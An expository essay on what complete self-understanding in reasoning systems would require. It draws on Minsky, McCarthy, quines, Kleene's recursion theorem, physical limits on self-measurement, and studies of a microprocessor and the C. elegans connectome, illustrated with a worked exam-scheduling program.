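# Complete self-understanding in reasoning systems, and what predicting oneself requires

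## What complete self-understanding would mean

Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists all study self-understanding in reasoning systems: what a person or program can learn about its own workings, and whether that knowledge lets it predict, explain and improve what it does. Most philosophers since Descartes have believed that people know their own minds in a markedly different way than they know the outside world, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), though they agree on little about what the difference is. Computers extended the subject from people to machines, and led to the claim that a machine could know itself better than any person does.

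Marvin Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, argued that machines are capable in principle of "more and better consciousness" than people have. He proposed giving programs ways to examine their own mechanisms while they run. He thought a program inspecting itself might be too slow to keep up with itself, but that keeping records would solve this problem. John McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, gave the simplest support for Minsky's claim. A designer can make every component of a machine's state or memory readable to the program that runs on it, whereas people, McCarthy noted, can observe their intentions but not the state of their brains at a more basic level.

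Neither McCarthy nor Minsky thought anyone had built such a machine. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) wrote that programs with the self-consciousness he had in mind did not yet exist, although some existing programs had components of it. Minsky said researchers still knew too little to write programs with enough common sense to understand even the simple problem-solving programs of his day.

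A system that can read everything about itself may still not know what it will do, or why. In *Mental Models*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky points out that a book contains knowledge without knowing any of it. In *Consciousness*, a draft book chapter, Minsky (2005) imagines a computer called HAL that stores snapshots of its entire state but looks at them only in emergencies, because interpreting them is so tedious. He doubted that seeing their own wiring would help people much either. Expecting such access to bring understanding involves a mistake that Alan Turing described in 1950. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he called it a fallacy to assume that a mind grasps all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. A program's code, memory and inputs may together settle everything it will do, but somebody still has to work out what that is.

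### Terms

*Access* is a system's ability to read its own stored states, records or program, whether or not it can interpret them. It is common and often trivial. In 2004 the US defence research agency held a meeting on self-aware computer systems. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri's account of it, *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, counts checking a battery level and producing a trace of one's own processing among the simple forms of awareness that systems already had.

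*Introspective transparency* is the supposed property of mental states of being directly evident to whoever has them, without inference. Philosophers have usually broken it into two claims. One is infallibility: a person who believes that she is in a certain mental state cannot be wrong. The other is self-intimation, or omniscience: being in the state is enough for knowing that one is in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests both on Kate, who trusts her mother but believes her therapist when he tells her that she does not. Kate holds a false belief about her own attitude and misses the attitude she has. Few if any philosophers now defend either claim for all mental states, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether some restricted version survives. (The "transparency method" in recent philosophy is a different idea, on which a person finds out whether she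 believes something by looking at the world and asking whether it is true.)

A system can have access to its own states without introspective transparency, and transparency without access. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes people's access to their own minds as "privileged", because their beliefs about their own mental states are more likely to amount to knowledge than their beliefs about other things, and as "peculiar", because others cannot use the same method in the same way. A program's access to its memory need have neither feature, since an engineer can read the same memory cells and may well understand them better. The contents of a memory cell are not self-evident either. A program that reads the number 3 in cell 6809 must still establish that it stands for the time slot of a chemistry exam. William James made the corresponding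 point about people in 1884, arguing that even direct contact with a mental state does not amount to knowledge of it until one classifies it, for example as pain or coldness.

A *self-model* is an internal representation of a system that the system can use to answer questions about itself. The emphasis on use comes from Minsky's 1965 paper *Matter, Mind and Models*, which defines an object as a model of something only relative to an observer, and only to the extent that the observer can use it to answer questions that interest him. A crude summary therefore counts as a self-model if it gives the system the right answers to a few important questions, whereas a log file that no process consults does not, however much it contains. For what they call explicit self-awareness, Amir and colleagues also require the self-model to take a form that the system's general reasoning can use. They distinguish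 this from self-monitoring, in which a system checks and adjusts its internal processes (as operating systems and insects both do), and from self-explanation, in which a system can recount and justify its actions.

*Self-prediction* is a system's forecast of its own future states, outputs or choices. Some useful forecasts are modest. McCarthy's example is a machine that knows it will notice if its battery runs low, or knows it may fail to notice because a sensor has broken. He thought conditional sentences like these were much more useful than "I am aware that I am aware".

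*Self-understanding* is having self-models that predict and explain one's own behaviour and guide changes to it, including in situations not yet met. An example that Amir and colleagues borrow from McCarthy shows why guiding change matters. When it is not swimming, a fish cannot review how it swam in order to swim better next time, but a self-aware swimming robot could. Turing had earlier suggested that a machine might help write its own programs and predict the effects of changes to its own structure. The definition does not require inner experience, so it can apply to both a person and a timetable program.

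### States, programs and simulations

The *state* of a system is everything about it at a given moment that affects what it will do next. Turing gives the example of a wheel that turns to the next of three positions every second unless someone holds it still with a lever. A lamp lights when the wheel is in one of those positions. The wheel's position is its state. A small table listing the next position for each current position and lever setting fully describes how the wheel moves. An onlooker who sees only the lamp can't always tell the wheel's position, because the lamp is dark in two of the three.

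The wheel is also a *deterministic system*, meaning that the same state and input always lead to the same next state. Ordinary computers are deterministic too, unless someone adds a source of chance, and Turing remarks that an onlooker cannot normally tell whether anyone has. A computer differs from the wheel in its number of states. The Manchester machine of 1950 had about 2^165,000, so nobody could write out its table, and its users described its behaviour through a program instead.

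A *program* is a list of instructions that the machine keeps in its memory alongside its data. This makes the self-reading machine possible, because it can read its instructions like anything else in memory. McCarthy thought programs that examine themselves would probably need a language such as Lisp, which represents programs directly as data.

An *interpreter* is a program that reads the text of another program and carries out each instruction as it reaches it. Minsky compares it to a beginner who has memorised the rules of musical notation and plays a piece very slowly, consulting the rules at each note, which a practised player no longer does. Minsky argues that interpretation, though slow, lets the performer examine each step before taking it.

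*Simulation* means working through a system's successive states to find out what it does. Turing showed that a digital computer with enough memory and speed can mimic any machine that moves between definite states, given a table of that machine's transitions. The simulated program can be a copy of the one running the simulation. However, the answer may not come early enough to count as a forecast, and no method can predict the behaviour of every program.

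### A program that schedules exams

A university could use a program to draw up its exam timetable. The program receives a list of exams, a list of clashes (two exams clash when some student sits both) and the number of time slots. It takes the exams in alphabetical order and puts each into the earliest slot that contains no clashing exam. When an exam fits nowhere, the program backtracks by moving the exam it placed last to that exam's next possible slot, then carries on from there. If that exam has no slots left, the program goes back one exam further. It can read its own code and the log in which it records every step. It uses no random numbers, so the same input always produces the same timetable and log.

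Suppose there are three slots and fifteen exams: Art, Botany, Calculus, Chemistry, ten language exams from Danish to Turkish, and Zoology. The language students take no other exams, so the language exams clash with nothing. Botany clashes with Art, and Chemistry clashes with Botany and Calculus. Zoology clashes with Art, Botany and Chemistry. The program puts Art in slot 1, Botany in slot 2, Calculus in slot 1, Chemistry in slot 3, and all ten language exams in slot 1. Zoology then clashes with an exam in every slot.

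The placement of Calculus caused the trouble by pushing Chemistry into slot 3. But the program returns to its latest choice, Turkish, moves it, and tries Zoology again, with the same result. It will work through all 3^10 = 59,049 arrangements of the language exams, and log 177,147 failed attempts to place Zoology (three for each arrangement), before it gets back to Calculus and moves it to slot 2. Chemistry then fits into slot 1 and Zoology into slot 3, and the timetable is finished.

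One can put four questions to this program:

1. What state are you in?
2. What will you output?
3. How long will you take?
4. Why do you get stuck?

### Three senses of "complete"

"Complete" self-understanding could mean any one of three things. A *complete description* records every state of the system, a *complete prediction* covers every future output, and a *complete explanation* accounts for every regularity in the system's behaviour.

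The scheduler automatically has a nearly complete description of its run, because its code, memory and log contain every step so far. It can also look up its current state. But when Zoology first fails, none of these records gives the number of failures still to come. They also don't contain an explanation of the run, though a good reader might construct one from the events they list.

A program can just as easily have prediction without the rest. Suppose the university only ever uses forty exam lists, and a technician stores each one in the program with its finished timetable and running time. The program can now answer the questions about output and duration at once for those lists, but it has no record of the states in between and no account of why one list takes a second and another an hour. If a student who sits both Danish and Art is added to a list, its stored answers may be wrong.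 This is why the definition of self-understanding includes situations a system has not yet met.

Someone could also have the explanation and lack the other two. The scheduler's slow runs happen because it revisits its latest choice instead of the one that caused the failure, so every irrelevant exam between the cause and the failure multiplies the delay. A person who understands this and the rest of the procedure can explain how the program behaves in general. She still cannot predict tomorrow's timetable before seeing tomorrow's list, and she does not know what is in cell 6809. Minsky made a similar distinction in 1965. He saw no logical obstacle to a machine understanding its own basic principles of operation, but he thought it impossible for a machine to analyse precisely what it is doing at each step as it does it, because it would never get past the first step.

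Of the four questions, the one about getting stuck is the hardest for the scheduler to answer by looking something up. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky called it much too crude for a program just to back up to an earlier decision and try something else, whereas a person would try to understand what had gone wrong. McCarthy wished that SNARK, a theorem-proving program by Mark Stickel, could observe that it was slow because it kept proving equivalent lemmas. Similarly, the scheduler would have to observe that Zoology depends on Art, Botany and Chemistry, and that moving language exams cannot help. This is a pattern across many thousands of failures, and no single line of the log contains it. To find it, a reader must already have some notion of one choice being relevant to another.

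McCarthy's example of colouring a map with four colours shows why an answer of that kind would be worth having. California has only three neighbours, so a colour will always remain for it, and one can leave it until last. With California set aside, Arizona has only three neighbours and can wait too. McCarthy reports that one can postpone every American state in this way and then colour the whole map without backtracking. The same method works for the exams. With three slots, any exam that clashes with at most two others can wait, which covers the ten languages, Calculus and Art. Without those, Botany, Chemistry and Zoology each clash with only two exams and can wait too. A scheduler that understood its own difficulty well enough to change its ordering rule would place the exams in the reverse of the order in which they were postponed, and finish in fifteen placements without backtracking.

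## Can a system contain a full description of itself?

The scheduler's records are only nearly complete, and a bigger disk would not complete them, because writing a log entry is itself a step the program takes. If the program logged that step too, it would then have to log the logging, and so on without end. The same regress seems to arise for any system that tries to hold a full description of itself, since the description would be part of the system and would have to include a description of the description. Even a program's text, which never changes while it runs, seems to raise the problem. A program 1,000 characters long cannot contain a quotation of its whole text, because the quotation would leave no characters for the rest of the program. A program can, however, produce its whole text from a part of it.

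### Programs that print themselves

A *quine* (after the philosopher W. V. Quine) is a program that prints its own complete text without reading it from a file. The trick also works in English:

> Write out the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction produces an exact copy of it. The words in quotation marks match only the first half of the instruction. The reader creates the second half by writing the same words again in quotation marks.

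Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give a quine in the programming language Python. A slightly shortened version of it is:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The first part of this line stores a 21-character text under the name `c`. In the stored text, `%r` marks a gap and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The last part of the line, `print(c % c)`, fills the gap with the same text in quotation marks and prints the result. The printout therefore consists of `c = `, the quoted text, and `; print(c % c)`, which together make up the whole 41-character program.

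The program uses the stored text twice. It follows the text as a pattern for laying out the line, and it copies the text as data into the gap where the text's own quotation belongs. Because copying fills the gap, the text does not have to describe itself, and the regress never starts. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that any new function has to appear twice, in the working part of such a program and in the stored description.

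### Kleene's recursion theorem

A program can do more with its own text than print it. The general result is the second recursion theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene. It applies to any mechanical procedure *f* that takes the text of a program, always finishes, and returns the text of another program. For every such *f*, there is a program *e* that computes the same function as *f*(*e*). The two texts may differ, but on each input the programs either give the same output or both run forever.

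If *f* turns any text *x* into a program that prints *x*, then *e* behaves like a program that prints *e*, which makes it a quine. If *f* instead turns *x* into an exam scheduler that prints *x* at the top of every timetable, then *e* is a scheduler that prints its own code there. A program can also perform any other computation on its own code, such as counting the lines or searching for a certain instruction.

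The standard proof is short:

1. For any program *x*, write a program *d*(*x*) that does the following. It runs *x* with the text of *x* as input, treats the result as a new program, and runs that program on whatever input *d*(*x*) itself received. One can always write *d*(*x*), even if running it would never finish.
2. Let *v* be a program that takes any *x* and computes *f*(*d*(*x*)).
3. Let *e* be *d*(*v*). When *e* runs, it first runs *v* on the text of *v*, which gives *f*(*d*(*v*)). Since *d*(*v*) is *e*, this is *f*(*e*). Then *e* runs *f*(*e*) on its input, so the two behave alike.

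In the third step, *v* is both the program and its input, the same double use as in the quine.

The exam scheduler can read its own code without Kleene's theorem by opening the file that holds it, but it then depends on the operating system to supply the text. The theorem shows that a program can obtain its own text without that help. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, drew a consequence for physics: any deterministic system capable of universal computation can contain a complete formal description of itself. He cautioned that a system may not be able to work out this description by observing itself, because no general method can infer a system's rules from its behaviour. He also cautioned that having the description does not make the system omniscient. Some of its behaviour remains unpredictable because no general method can tell whether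 a program will ever stop (the halting problem).

### Machines that build themselves

John von Neumann encountered the regress in the late 1940s, when he asked how a machine could reproduce. Machines seemed able to build only things simpler than themselves, whereas organisms have offspring as complex as they are. A machine that builds a copy of itself needs a blueprint, and the copy needs one too if it is to reproduce. If the blueprint had to include a drawing of itself, nobody could finish drawing it.

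Von Neumann's solution, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, uses three machines and a tape. The constructor can build any machine from a coded blueprint. The copier duplicates a tape without interpreting it. The controller operates the other two. The tape carries a blueprint of the constructor, copier and controller, but not of the tape. First the controller has the copier make two copies of the tape. Then it has the constructor use one of them to build a new constructor, copier and controller out of loose parts. Finally it attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it. The offspring now has everything its parent had, including a blueprint.

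A fourth machine with some other function can be added to the three, and the offspring inherit it as long as the blueprint describes it. Random errors in the fourth machine's description produce variations that later generations inherit. Errors in the description of the original three usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this kind of arrangement is necessary for any finite, self-contained program that can rewrite any part of itself in a chosen way. They claim that such a program must have a body that does the work, a description from which the entire body can be generated, and an interpreter that reads the description and expands it. For the other direction, they give a companion theorem that a program in their standard form can turn itself into any other program through a finite series of changes.

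"Self-contained" is a strong condition. A scheduler that uses the computer's text editor and compiler to change its own code does not meet it, so it need not contain the three parts. Zhang and colleagues also hold that today's language models lack complete access to themselves, but they base this on their assessment of how the models are built, not on the theorem. They start from textbook results, and anyone can run the quine. But the two theorems appeared in the journal *Entropy* in August 2026, and nobody except the journal's referees seems to have checked the proofs yet.

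### What fits into memory

The text of a program is only a small part of its state. Suppose the exam scheduler runs on a machine with 8 million bits of memory (one megabyte). Its code might take 80,000 bits and the exam list 20,000. The log of 177,147 failed attempts to place Zoology, at 32 bits each, takes about 5.7 million. All of this fits in memory, but a separate copy of the machine's current state does not, because it would need all 8 million bits. In general, a machine with *n* bits of memory has no room for a second, verbatim copy of its *n*-bit state.

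A compressed record could be shorter, but it could not be correct for every state. A machine with 8 bits has 256 possible states. If 4 of those bits hold a record of the whole machine, the record can take only 16 values, and each value can fully describe only one state. The record is therefore accurate in at most 16 of the 256 states. In a machine with 1,000 bits and a 500-bit record, the record is accurate in at most one of every 2^500 states.

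An engineer can get around this by restricting the machine to the few states in which its record is accurate. In the 8-bit machine, for example, the last four bits could always repeat the first four. Half the memory would then describe the whole, but the machine would have only four bits to work with.

The scheduler already has a full description of its current state that is shorter than a copy. It is deterministic, so its starting state (including the code and the exam list) and the number of steps taken so far determine the contents of every memory cell. To find out what is in cell 6809, someone would have to rerun the program from the beginning for that number of steps, which takes time and a second machine's worth of memory. The description also becomes false if a hardware fault flips a bit in cell 6809, because the starting state and the step count stay the same.

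### Measuring oneself from inside

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved a similar limit on measurement. No observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that includes the observer. This holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance affects how the system develops. For the classical case, *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) gives a reason similar to the one for memory. The observer can vary in fewer independent ways than the whole system, so some different states of the system leave the observer in the same state. Breuer's theorem concerns present states, so it does not rule out keeping records of earlier ones.

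*Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts, 2018) reaches a related conclusion without counting states. It uses a *diagonal argument*, a proof that constructs a case contradicting whatever answer a supposedly perfect procedure gives about it. In Aerts's model, an observer interacts with a system and ends up in a state that indicates "yes" or "no". An observer is also a physical system, so it can observe itself. In outline, the argument concerns the property of indicating "no" when observing oneself. An observer that could test for this property perfectly would have to indicate "yes" about itself exactly when it indicates "no". This is impossible, so every observer has at least one definite property that it cannot observe perfectly. The argument does not show that an observer would have a practical reason to check any such property.

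Svozil's own argument against perfect self-inspection is also diagonal, but it needs the extra assumption that measuring something always changes it. He imagines a list of all possible measurements and then defines a new one. The new measurement, applied to any measurement on the list, gives a disturbed version of the result that the listed measurement gives when applied to itself. If the new measurement were on the list, its result when applied to itself would have to equal a disturbed version of that same result, which is impossible under the assumption that a disturbance always changes the result.

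How much this matters depends on the system. Svozil grants that in classical physics the disturbance can be made arbitrarily small, for instance by coupling a very light measuring device to a very heavy object. In quantum physics the device and the object must exchange at least one quantum, which sets a lower limit on the disturbance. A computer works well above that limit, so when the scheduler reads the 3 in cell 6809, the cell still contains a 3.

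The most recent work, *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026), derives limits from how a physical system stores information. Any stored self-model uses a finite number of stable configurations, such as the voltage ranges that stand for 0 and 1. Each configuration covers a great many exact physical states, so the system contains differences that its self-model cannot represent. Fagan states explicitly that this has nothing to do with logical paradox. According to a second proposition, two states that the self-model represents identically can later develop differently, so the self-model cannot fully predict the system.

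The first proposition is a counting argument that readers can check. The second is less secure because its proof assumes that small physical differences will eventually grow large enough to matter, and engineers design digital circuits to prevent this. In Fagan's own description, the voltage in an inverter, the circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, settles into the same range whatever its exact starting value. While the hardware works properly, a computer's self-model can therefore leave out the exact voltages without losing anything that affects the next logical state. The paper is a preprint that attempts much more, including an account of gravity, but the counting argument does not depend on the rest.

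Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, asked what happens if we assume an observer has full access to itself. Their observers are made of classical particles, each with a position and a momentum, and learn about other objects by interacting with them. An observer's record may reflect only part of its state, such as the positions of its particles, or all of it. A record of the full state does not require a separate copy, because the state serves as its own record.

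Such an observer still cannot learn everything about other things. If it starts with only partial information about its measuring apparatus, it can learn at most half of an object's variables. Gonda and colleagues also proved that some limit remains whenever measurements must be repeatable, meaning that a second measurement gives the same result as the first. They assume that the observer knows which interaction produced its record, because the record alone does not show what was measured. These results come from a toy model in an August 2026 preprint, with proofs in the appendices, and show only that complete access to oneself does not guarantee complete knowledge of anything else.

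### A theorem about all physical systems

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, make the broadest claim. It covers any finite physical system, assuming that the system and its surroundings interact weakly enough to count as separate (in quantum terms, not entangled). Whatever passes between them crosses a boundary that carries a limited number of bits. To get a meaningful measurement from those bits, the system needs a standard of comparison, as someone measuring a table needs a metre stick. Fields and colleagues call such a standard, physically built into the system, a *quantum reference frame*.

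Their Theorem 1 states that a system cannot use a reference frame to determine that frame's size, how much of the boundary it reads, or its complete input-output function (what it would output for every possible input). Nor can the system use the frame to determine these things about its other frames. One component of a system also cannot determine the size or input-output function of another component's frames, and the same is true for the frames of outside systems.

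The proof again relies on counting. A frame that reads ten bits needs more than ten internal parts to process them, so those ten bits cannot reveal the state of every part. Another frame in the same system reads different bits and does not receive all of the first frame's inputs. The frames of other systems are at least partly beyond the boundary.

Fields and colleagues say that, for classical systems, the theorem also follows from a result Edward Moore published in 1956 about machines whose internal workings can't be observed. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) explains that a finite number of observations can show that such a machine has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more. Turing's wheel, for example, lights its lamp every third second if nobody touches the lever. An onlooker who watches it for a year cannot rule out a machine with more states that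 counts the seconds and behaves differently in the second year. According to Fields and colleagues, a system that observes itself is in the same position as the onlooker.

So the theorem limits what a system can find out by measuring, not what it can contain. A quine does not measure anything, and its text is correct because of how somebody wrote it. A frame's size can also be stored briefly, since ten bits can express any number up to 1,023. A designer could therefore store the correct size in the system, although the system could not establish it by using that frame.

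Fields and colleagues accept much of this. They write that their results do not prevent a system from having a model of itself, or one component from using a model of another to influence it. But they do rule out a system building such a model from observation alone, or testing it by observation. They add that giving the system its own program would not help in general, because Rice's theorem states that no general method can work out from a program's text what function it computes.

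### Incomplete or confabulated?

From this they conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory" in humans and every other system. To confabulate is to give a made-up account while sincerely believing it. The theorem does not support this conclusion, which is much stronger than the claim that self-knowledge is incomplete.

An incomplete account can still be entirely true. McCarthy's machine, for example, knows that it will notice a low battery, though it may know very little else about itself. A system can also test its self-model. A single test can refute a wrong model, although no finite series of tests can confirm a complete one. If a robot's self-model puts the reach of its arm at 80 centimetres, the robot can try to touch a cup 75 centimetres away and may find that it cannot. Moore's theorem allows this kind of learning, since under it observation can establish that a machine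 has at least certain states.

The argument would also prove too much. Theorem 1 applies to other systems as well as to oneself, and Fields and colleagues stress that models of oneself face the same restrictions as models of the environment. If an account of a system were confabulated whenever we couldn't determine the system's complete input-output function, then physics and a mechanic's knowledge of an engine would be confabulated too.

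Their evidence that people confabulate comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that people explaining their own behaviour relied on shared theories about its causes instead of the actual causes. This finding about people does not follow from the theorem, which is equally compatible with a creature that has few beliefs about itself, all of them correct.

One of their examples shows how much depends on a system's design. They argue that Theorem 1 prevents any artificial neural network from representing to itself whether it is in training. They say that sending the network a signal would not help, because the signal would have a constant value in each mode. But this assumes that the network's units process only ordinary inputs and its connections process only the corrections made in training. In practice, the units also process examples during training, so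 a signal set to 1 in training and 0 in use would reach the same units with two different values, and the units could respond to the difference.

The theorem does support the more modest conclusion that adding monitors will not make a self-model complete, because each new monitor is another component and has the same limits as the components it watches. Fields and colleagues apply this to programs that edit themselves. They argue that the part making a change cannot fully determine what the change will do to the part it alters. Zhang and colleagues hold that a program can rewrite any part of itself, but they also prove that no general method can decide whether a rewrite is an improvement. The two papers are therefore compatible on this point. A program that holds its own text can replace line 12 with any other line, but may be unable to work out everything the new version will do.

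## Why access to one's own workings is not yet understanding

None of these limits stops a system from reading a great deal about itself. In *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, Minsky (1984) explained why he doubted people would learn much from a clear view of their own nerve connections.

### Minsky's argument

Minsky's main example is walking. To turn a corner, a walker tips towards the inside of the turn, begins to fall, and catches the fall with the next step, which pushes the body in the new direction. This involves hundreds of muscles, bones and joints, but the walker knows nothing of it and only decides which way to go. Minsky held that people steer their thoughts the same way, using simple signals to set off machinery they do not understand, much as a driver turns a wheel without knowing how the steering works.

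Minsky argued that even if the walker could see and hear the signals in her spinal cord, she would probably not understand how she walks. One reason he gave is that a theory has to come from somewhere other than the signals. Researchers had recorded such signals for decades, and the partial theories they had by 1984 drew on three centuries of mechanics and a century of control engineering. Without some idea of what a theory of walking might look like, the walker would not know what to look for. Minsky thought meditation would not help either, because people who suspend their usual ways of thinking also suspend the parts of the mind that have learned to interpret complicated things.

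The other reason is that the parts of a mind use different codes. Minsky suspected that the brain contains as many as a hundred kinds of computer, each with its own way of representing things. Conscious thought has terms for choosing among things a person knows how to do, whereas a small mechanism far below it has only a few signals for one narrow job. Human languages are hard to translate because words have too many possible meanings, but Minsky argued that tiny codes are hard to translate because they have too few. If two mechanisms each do only a few things, there may be no match between what one does and what the other does.

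Access to one's own workings is useful, even though it is insufficient without theory. The researchers needed the recordings as well as mechanics. Minsky mentioned biofeedback devices, which turn nerve signals into sounds or pictures and can help people learn more quickly to use an injured limb. He thought they worked without helping anyone understand the circuits. He also accepted that knowing how a thing works makes it easier to repair and to adapt to new purposes.

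The point about codes is weaker, because one can understand a mechanism without translating its signals. The two states of a thermostat's switch mean nothing by themselves, but anyone can explain in English what the switch does by mentioning the heater and the room's temperature, for which the switch has no signals. This leaves a narrower version of Minsky's point, that a part's signals reveal little to a reader who does not know the part's place in the whole. It is a conjecture about minds from an essay on a science fiction novel, but one can test something like it on some systems.

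### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understand completely. It was used in the Apple I computer and, in an almost identical version, in an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how all its 3,510 transistors connect, and built a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording used this simulation to run the opening seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

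They knew what a good answer would look like, because computer science students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. To add two numbers, it sends them from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

None of the methods uncovered this organisation. In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. A further 186 each stopped just one game. The chip's transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which a particular game may or may not need as it starts up, but a researcher who saw only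 these results might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

Other methods gave results that were just as misleading. A few transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last dot on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that holds results), but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

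The most successful method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Two matched the chip's clock signals, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording identified these patterns by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, so someone without that list would have had six unexplained patterns.

Jonas and Kording's suggested remedies support Minsky's claim about theory. They wrote that the most obvious help would have been better theories, since researchers who knew that the chip contained adders could have looked for them. They also wanted experiments that isolate a single computation and analyses that search for parts within parts. Their study is limited because they judged for themselves what counted as a satisfying understanding and tested only the start of three games. A chip also differs from a brain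 in many ways, but most of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand, since it is small and deterministic and has only one type of transistor.

The study also shows that, with access to the wiring and the behaviour of a single transistor, a simulation can reproduce the chip's activity exactly without a theory of the whole. In the terms used for the scheduler, the simulation provides a complete description of the chip and a complete prediction of its activity for any given game and input, but no explanation.

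### A worm with a known wiring diagram

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has some 300 neurons. In 1986, after fifteen years of work, biologists published a wiring diagram of its nervous system, pieced together from several animals. It showed about 5,000 chemical synapses (junctions where one neuron releases a substance that acts on the next) and 600 direct electrical connections. Researchers have since mapped the complete brain or its main mass of nerve fibres in about ten individual worms, more than for any other species, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

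Forty years later, nobody can use the diagram to predict a worm's behaviour in general. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, simulates the worm from its electrical channels up to its muscles. The simulated worm can do basic crawling, but it cannot learn, follow a smell or seek out a temperature. A newer model, BAAIWorm, combines simple sensing with a realistic zigzag path. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe neural networks that learned from recordings of 284 worms and can forecast neural activity for about 20 seconds. These networks extrapolate from earlier activity and do not link that activity to behaviour.

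In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) directly tested how well the worm's wiring diagram predicts its neurons' responses to one another. They used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. Then they simulated the same experiment on a model based on the wiring diagram. Pairs for which the model predicted a large response did tend to respond more strongly. But over all pairs, the model's predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time.

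Part of the reason is that neurons also communicate without direct connections, by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides that drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells. For example, a neuron called RID strongly affected three types of neuron to which it has no direct connection, and the effect shrank or vanished in mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides in the usual way. Even in the mutants, the wiring predicted responses poorly. The wiring diagram also leaves out how strong many connections are, and whether they excite or inhibit. Randi and colleagues had to estimate these properties, and they note that wrong assumptions in their model would account for some of the disagreement. Their worms were also immobilised, and came from a strain that moves less than normal.

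The worm differs from the microprocessor because its wiring diagram omits things that affect what its neurons do next. Researchers had every transistor and wire of the chip and still lacked an explanation. More access does help with the worm, since predictions of its spontaneous neural activity improved when Randi and colleagues replaced the wiring with the neural responses they had measured.

Researchers have made most progress by choosing one behaviour and asking what it depends on. Cohen and Dunkel (2026), in *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics*, wrote that no complete model predicted behaviour from neural activity, and proposed one for how worms crawl. It uses only 12 neurons, which earlier work had linked to movement, and four states: forward, reverse and turns to either side. They report that it describes recorded worms accurately. They also use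 it to suggest which neurons to activate to steer a worm along a chosen path, but leave that experiment to others.

Talya Kramer, Steven Flavell and colleagues explained how worms turn towards smells they like and away from those they dislike, in a study SoylentNews reported in 2026. They followed ten neurons through the sequence and found one whose activity predicted the direction of the coming turn. When they removed tyramine, a chemical signal from another neuron, both the navigation and the sequence of activity were largely disrupted. Producing this causal account of one behaviour, supported by an experiment, took far more than reading the worms' wiring.

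Realistic behaviour by itself is poor evidence of understanding. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) connected a wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly. Signals from the fly's body went into the worm's network, and an artificial neural network learned by trial and error to convert the output into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very realistically, but the model explains nothing about either animal because no fly has a worm's nervous system.

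### Fourteen million lines or one sentence

The exam scheduler has the same kind of access to itself that the chip's investigators had, and its log poses the same problem on a small scale. Suppose the university adds four language exams that clash with no others and fall alphabetically between Danish and Turkish. The number of failed attempts to place Zoology then rises from 177,147 to 3^15 = 14,348,907, and the log has a line for each. A programmer would learn more from a one-sentence report by the scheduler that it keeps re-exploring the same dead end.

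The sentence is much shorter than the log, but compressing the log would not be enough to produce it. Slot 1 always fails because of Art, slot 2 because of Botany and slot 3 because of Chemistry, so a routine that groups identical entries would reduce fourteen million lines to three, each with a count. The counts would show repetition, but repetition is often harmless, as when a program prints a letter to every student. To recognise a dead end, a reader also has to see that the language exams are irrelevant.

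A scheduler that could detect this would go straight back to the latest exam that contributed to the failure, a technique called backjumping. Of the three exams blocking Zoology, the latest is Chemistry. Chemistry can't move, because Calculus blocks slot 1 and Botany blocks slot 2. The scheduler therefore goes back to Calculus, the latest exam that could still make a difference, and moves it to slot 2. Everything else then fits. With backjumping, Zoology fails three times instead of 14,348,907.

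McCarthy wanted the theorem prover SNARK to notice when its lemmas (intermediate results on the way to a proof) were equivalent, which would take a similar insight. "Everyone who sits Botany sits Art" and "nobody who misses Art sits Botany" are equivalent, but a program that compares them letter by letter will count them as two results. To notice the duplication, the program needs a concept of equivalence, which a complete list of its lemmas does not supply. In the logic that such provers use, no general method can decide for every pair of sentences whether they are equivalent, so even a useful monitor would catch only the common cases.

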